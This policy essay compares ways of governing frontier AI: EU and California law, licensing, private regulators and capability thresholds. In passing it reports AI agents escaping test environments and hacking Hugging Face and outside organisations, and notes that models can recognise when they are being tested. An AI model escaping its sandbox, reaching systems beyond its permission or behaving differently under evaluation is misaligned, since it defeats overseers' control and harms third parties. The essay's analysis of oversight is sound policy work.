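But the result doesn't show how dangerous the released model is, because AISI switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test is better evidence of what might happen if somebody stole the model or got past its safeguards. Measuring how well the safeguards work requires separate tests in which people try to defeat them.

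Zero Energy also became outdated much sooner than AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have doubled while AISI was building the network.

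AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within days, and the public learned the results about two weeks later. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it with safeguards. AISI's results supported the rating, but AISI had no power to delay the launch. The official response was aimed largely at organisations other than OpenAI. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for all organisations. A sandbox normally requires the company on trial to take precautions for the public, but here hospitals and small businesses had to improve their own defences against a technology they had not agreed to test.

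Staged release and government testing share a sandbox's most useful features, since they limit access and produce evidence before wider use, but they lack an outside authority that can refuse entry, set conditions and end the trial. Adding one would help assign responsibility and gather evidence, but even a strict regulator could not reverse the theft of a model.

### Which uses of AI suit a trial?

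Many uses of frontier models meet the six conditions reasonably well. A law firm can try a drafting tool on 50 contracts, have a lawyer read every one, and stop using the tool if it makes too many mistakes. A shop can let an AI agent order up to £500 of stock a week from suppliers who accept returns. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is a harder case, because a bad renewal can injure somebody permanently. But the trial excludes the most dangerous drugs, doctors check the early decisions, and one mistake doesn't make thousands of other people ill.

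Such a trial doesn't suit some abilities, including breaking into well-defended networks, helping somebody make a biological weapon, and acting on a large scale without human control. A regulator can't let 100 members of the public try out a model's knowledge of pathogens and wait to see whether anybody gets hurt. It needs evidence from closed tests and expert attacks on the safeguards before the public gets access, and those tests also need strong security.

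The same model may have both harmless uses and dangerous abilities. A regulator can approve a law firm's drafting tool based on a trial, but it should not treat that approval as a judgement on the model behind it.

Even a single safeguard can be partly suitable for a trial. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users soon complained that the filters were too broad. Such complaints make it easier to find harmless requests that the filters wrongly block. Users have no reason to complain when a filter lets a dangerous request through, so Anthropic has to find those failures by monitoring how people use the model and paying experts to attack it.

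## How could flexible rules be combined with binding limits?

Governments can keep revising their rules for frontier AI and still set limits that no company may cross, much as San Francisco did with its scooter permits. Legislators put the duties, official powers and penalties in a statute, which changes slowly. An agency or standards body puts the technical detail in a code that it can rewrite within months.

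The EU and California both have frontier AI laws that roughly combine flexible rules with binding limits, but only the EU's law lets officials take a model off the market. Other proposals would require a licence, have private companies supervise developers, or require safeguards for models with particular abilities. These differences matter most when a developer finds a danger that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

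### The EU's duties and its code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across a whole society or economy. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also move the threshold or add models below it to the group, and neither requires a new law.

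The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the duties some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

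Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. Companies already had similar voluntary frameworks, and developers still propose their own risk levels, but an official can now challenge those levels.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

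### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It was particularly interested in OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relaying a Euronews report. Among other things, it asked whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

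*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

An investigation would have to deal with the Act's research exemption. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

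A company can therefore argue that its agents were in a closed test and that the Act did not apply. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies' argument looks fairly strong for an unreleased model, because the Act describes real-world testing as a planned trial to gather data. An agent that escapes and hacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the escape is an accident.

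The argument is weaker for a model already on the market, because the duty to manage its risks continues after release. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) describes the OpenAI incident as involving both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The Act might cover the weaker model but not the stronger one, which is hard to defend as policy. Lawmakers and legal experts were already asking in September whether the EU should extend the law to the testing phase, according to MLex (2026).

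When the EU's powers begin may matter more than any fine. If they begin only at a model's release, they don't cover any of the internal use before it, which lasted about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4.

### California's published promises

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy. The state lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it.

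| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10²⁵ training calculations, with exceptions | Above 10²⁶, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| **Safety framework** | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | The developer must publish it and follow it |
| **Incident reports** | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
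| **Power over a model** | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None in this law |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

California's law legally binds a developer to the promises in its published framework, but only while they remain there. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

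The first big test of California's AI safety law went badly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state found that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain why. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not during an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

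State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

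New York and Illinois now have similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face case showed that California's legislators had guessed wrong about what the first serious incident would look like, which matters because the law's definition determines what the state finds out. The case doesn't refute the argument for transparency, since legislators can widen the definition. Ziosi also lists incident reporting among the parts of the system that California needs to strengthen.

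### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for such a system in May 2023, with an agency that could also revoke licences. The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them, but opposed similar rules for much weaker models. In the summer of 2026, the head of Google DeepMind called for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI, and the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator, according to Faegre Drinker. Either body could exist without issuing licences.

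The main advantage of a licence is that the company has to prove its case. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous. By the time the company gave up, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States.

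Drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, but nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI model is safe. If developers need a licence before training, the authority can step in early enough to prevent theft and accidents, but it has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Waiting until just before release gives it much better evidence, though employees may have used the model for months by then. A government could require licences at both points, or it could require one licence for internal use of models above some level of ability and another for release.

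Critics such as Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argue that licensing would suppress open-source AI and protect the largest companies from competition. The concern is reasonable even if the companies calling for licensing are sincere. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't promise to withdraw the model later, so a strict authority would probably refuse it a licence for the most dangerous abilities.

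### Private overseers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and license private companies to act as regulators. Each AI developer would have to hire one of them. The private regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers, and the government would revoke the licences of those that failed to achieve the outcomes.

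Private regulators could ease the shortage of officials who understand AI, because they can pay specialists more and work in several countries. They might also revise their methods every month. Japan's cryptocurrency association already does part of this job, although its members don't choose between rival associations.

The danger is that developers choose the most lenient regulator. In Europe, makers of medical devices pay private bodies to certify their products, and the French company PIP was certified this way while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved PIP's quality controls for years and announced its visits in advance. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. French officials found the fraud in 2010, after doctors reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

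Hadfield and Clark expected the government to prevent such failures by monitoring outcomes. That works for common accidents, but catastrophes are so rare that a private regulator could have a clean record without meeting the limit. The government would also have to inspect the regulator's methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to hire from outside.

California legislators have considered a voluntary version. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and the original bill would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The 2025 *Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar exchange, but its protection would cover only harm from customers' misuse. Legal protection gives developers a reason to seek certification,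 but an injured person may lose a claim because a body paid by the developer certified the model.

### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, a developer must add a predetermined safeguard, or stop, once a test shows a certain ability. European drone regulators similarly require stronger evidence from an operator when the risk score is higher. AI companies' voluntary frameworks already contain such thresholds, but a shared threshold would be harder for a single company to change.

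On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

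They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier that month. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

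A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Pachocki expects major new abilities when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers can calculate the score for any language model. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better guide than the number of training calculations alone, because developers keep getting more out of each calculation.

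Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but had three objections to using this measure as a limit. First, it misses much of what makes a model capable, because it covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Second, it is easy to game. Third, it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, since that would improve their models without using up the limit.

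Some evidence supports Kaplan's first objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that, among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that also held for closed models, which Ivanov doubts, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That delay would be useful, but the limit would not cap ability.

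Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. If the first model treats the word as a single token, its score is −ln(1/4), or 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average score per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word equally well. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring the score per character would mostly solve this, but Kaplan's objections need a different or additional test.

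### One discovery under five systems

Suppose a developer finds in March that an unreleased model can break into water companies' control systems and change the chemical dose without human help. Nobody expected this, so no code or threshold covers it, and their next update is due in September. Employees already use the model for research.

| | Who learns of it | Who can stop the model | How fast | On what proof |
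|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU law** | The AI Office, if it asks or when it gets the release report | The Commission after release; its power over internal use is in dispute | No fixed time | Evidence of a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| **California's law** | The state's emergency office, in a confidential summary of internal risks | Only the developer | When the developer chooses | Whatever its framework requires |
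| **Licensing** | The authority, at the next application or report | The authority, for any stage that needs a licence | At once if the developer has no licence yet | The developer must show that the model is safe |
| **Regulatory market** | The private regulator | The private regulator or the government | Possibly days | The risk exceeds the government's limit |
| **Capability threshold** | The developer, and officials if it must report results | Nobody, until somebody adds the ability to the list | September, or at once under a general clause | A test result above the threshold |

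Licensing is best at preventing release, because a model stays off the market unless the authority approves it. If the licence covers only release, however, licensing is no better than the EU's law at stopping internal use. A capability threshold is the fastest system for listed dangers but the slowest for unlisted ones. Perplexity might not help with an unlisted danger either, since the model could have acquired the skill through reinforcement learning.

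California's emergency office normally gets its summary of internal risks every three months, so it might hear about the water systems in June, and SB 53 would give it no power to act. Japan's proposed law would let officials order safeguards, but only once they had a reason to ask about the model.

The EU's law has the strongest sanctions once a model is on sale, but its procedure is slow. The hacking incidents became public in July, the AI Office sent its formal requests in October, and the Commission was still reading the answers in December. Some of that time was spent setting up a new enforcement system. In the water case, though, three months would be enough for a thief or a careless employee to cause the harm.

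Two additions to the statute would close much of this gap. One is a duty to report any test result that suggests a severe danger, whether or not a code mentions it. The other is a temporary stop order that an official could issue on incomplete evidence but that would lapse unless the official justified it. Aviation regulators have a similar power. In January 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew out of one in flight, before anybody knew the cause. It approved inspections that let the planes return to service less than three weeks later.

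An order to stop an AI system should cover the developer's internal use, and officials should have to give their reasons, at least confidentially. According to Anthropic, the US order against Claude Fable 5 lacked specific reasons. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that a developer can obey an order to stop internal work.

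### What binding limits could cost

The first drawback is delay. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models could complete tasks nearly seven times as long by the end of such a review. A slow authority would hold back useful products, including tools that hospitals and water companies could use to defend themselves. Delay can also be valuable, as when Anthropic's partners fixed software flaws before others had access to Mythos.

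A threshold set too low burdens harmless models, and one set too high misses dangerous ones. In 2018 the US Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter approach had impeded supervision. Companies can also design products to pass a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Frontier models can sometimes recognise tests too, even though nobody planned it. Several measures, including some that the developer doesn't know beforehand, are harder to defeat than one published score.

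Large companies find fixed costs easier to bear. A compliance cost of €10 million a year would be 0.05% of turnover for a company with €20 billion and 10% for one with €100 million. California therefore exempts smaller developers from most of its frontier AI law, which protects competition but would be a mistake if a small company trained a very dangerous model. Few companies have completed California's staged permits for driverless cars, although the cost of the technology may explain this as much as the permits do.

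Companies can also move, as Uber did when it took its self-driving cars to Arizona. The EU limits this problem by regulating access to its market, so a developer in San Francisco has to comply if it wants European customers. Some developers may stay out instead, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from Europe because of uncertainty about regulation. But a developer that only uses a model internally doesn't need customers for it, so it can work wherever the rules are weakest. If the model were stolen or escaped, it could still harm people in Europe.
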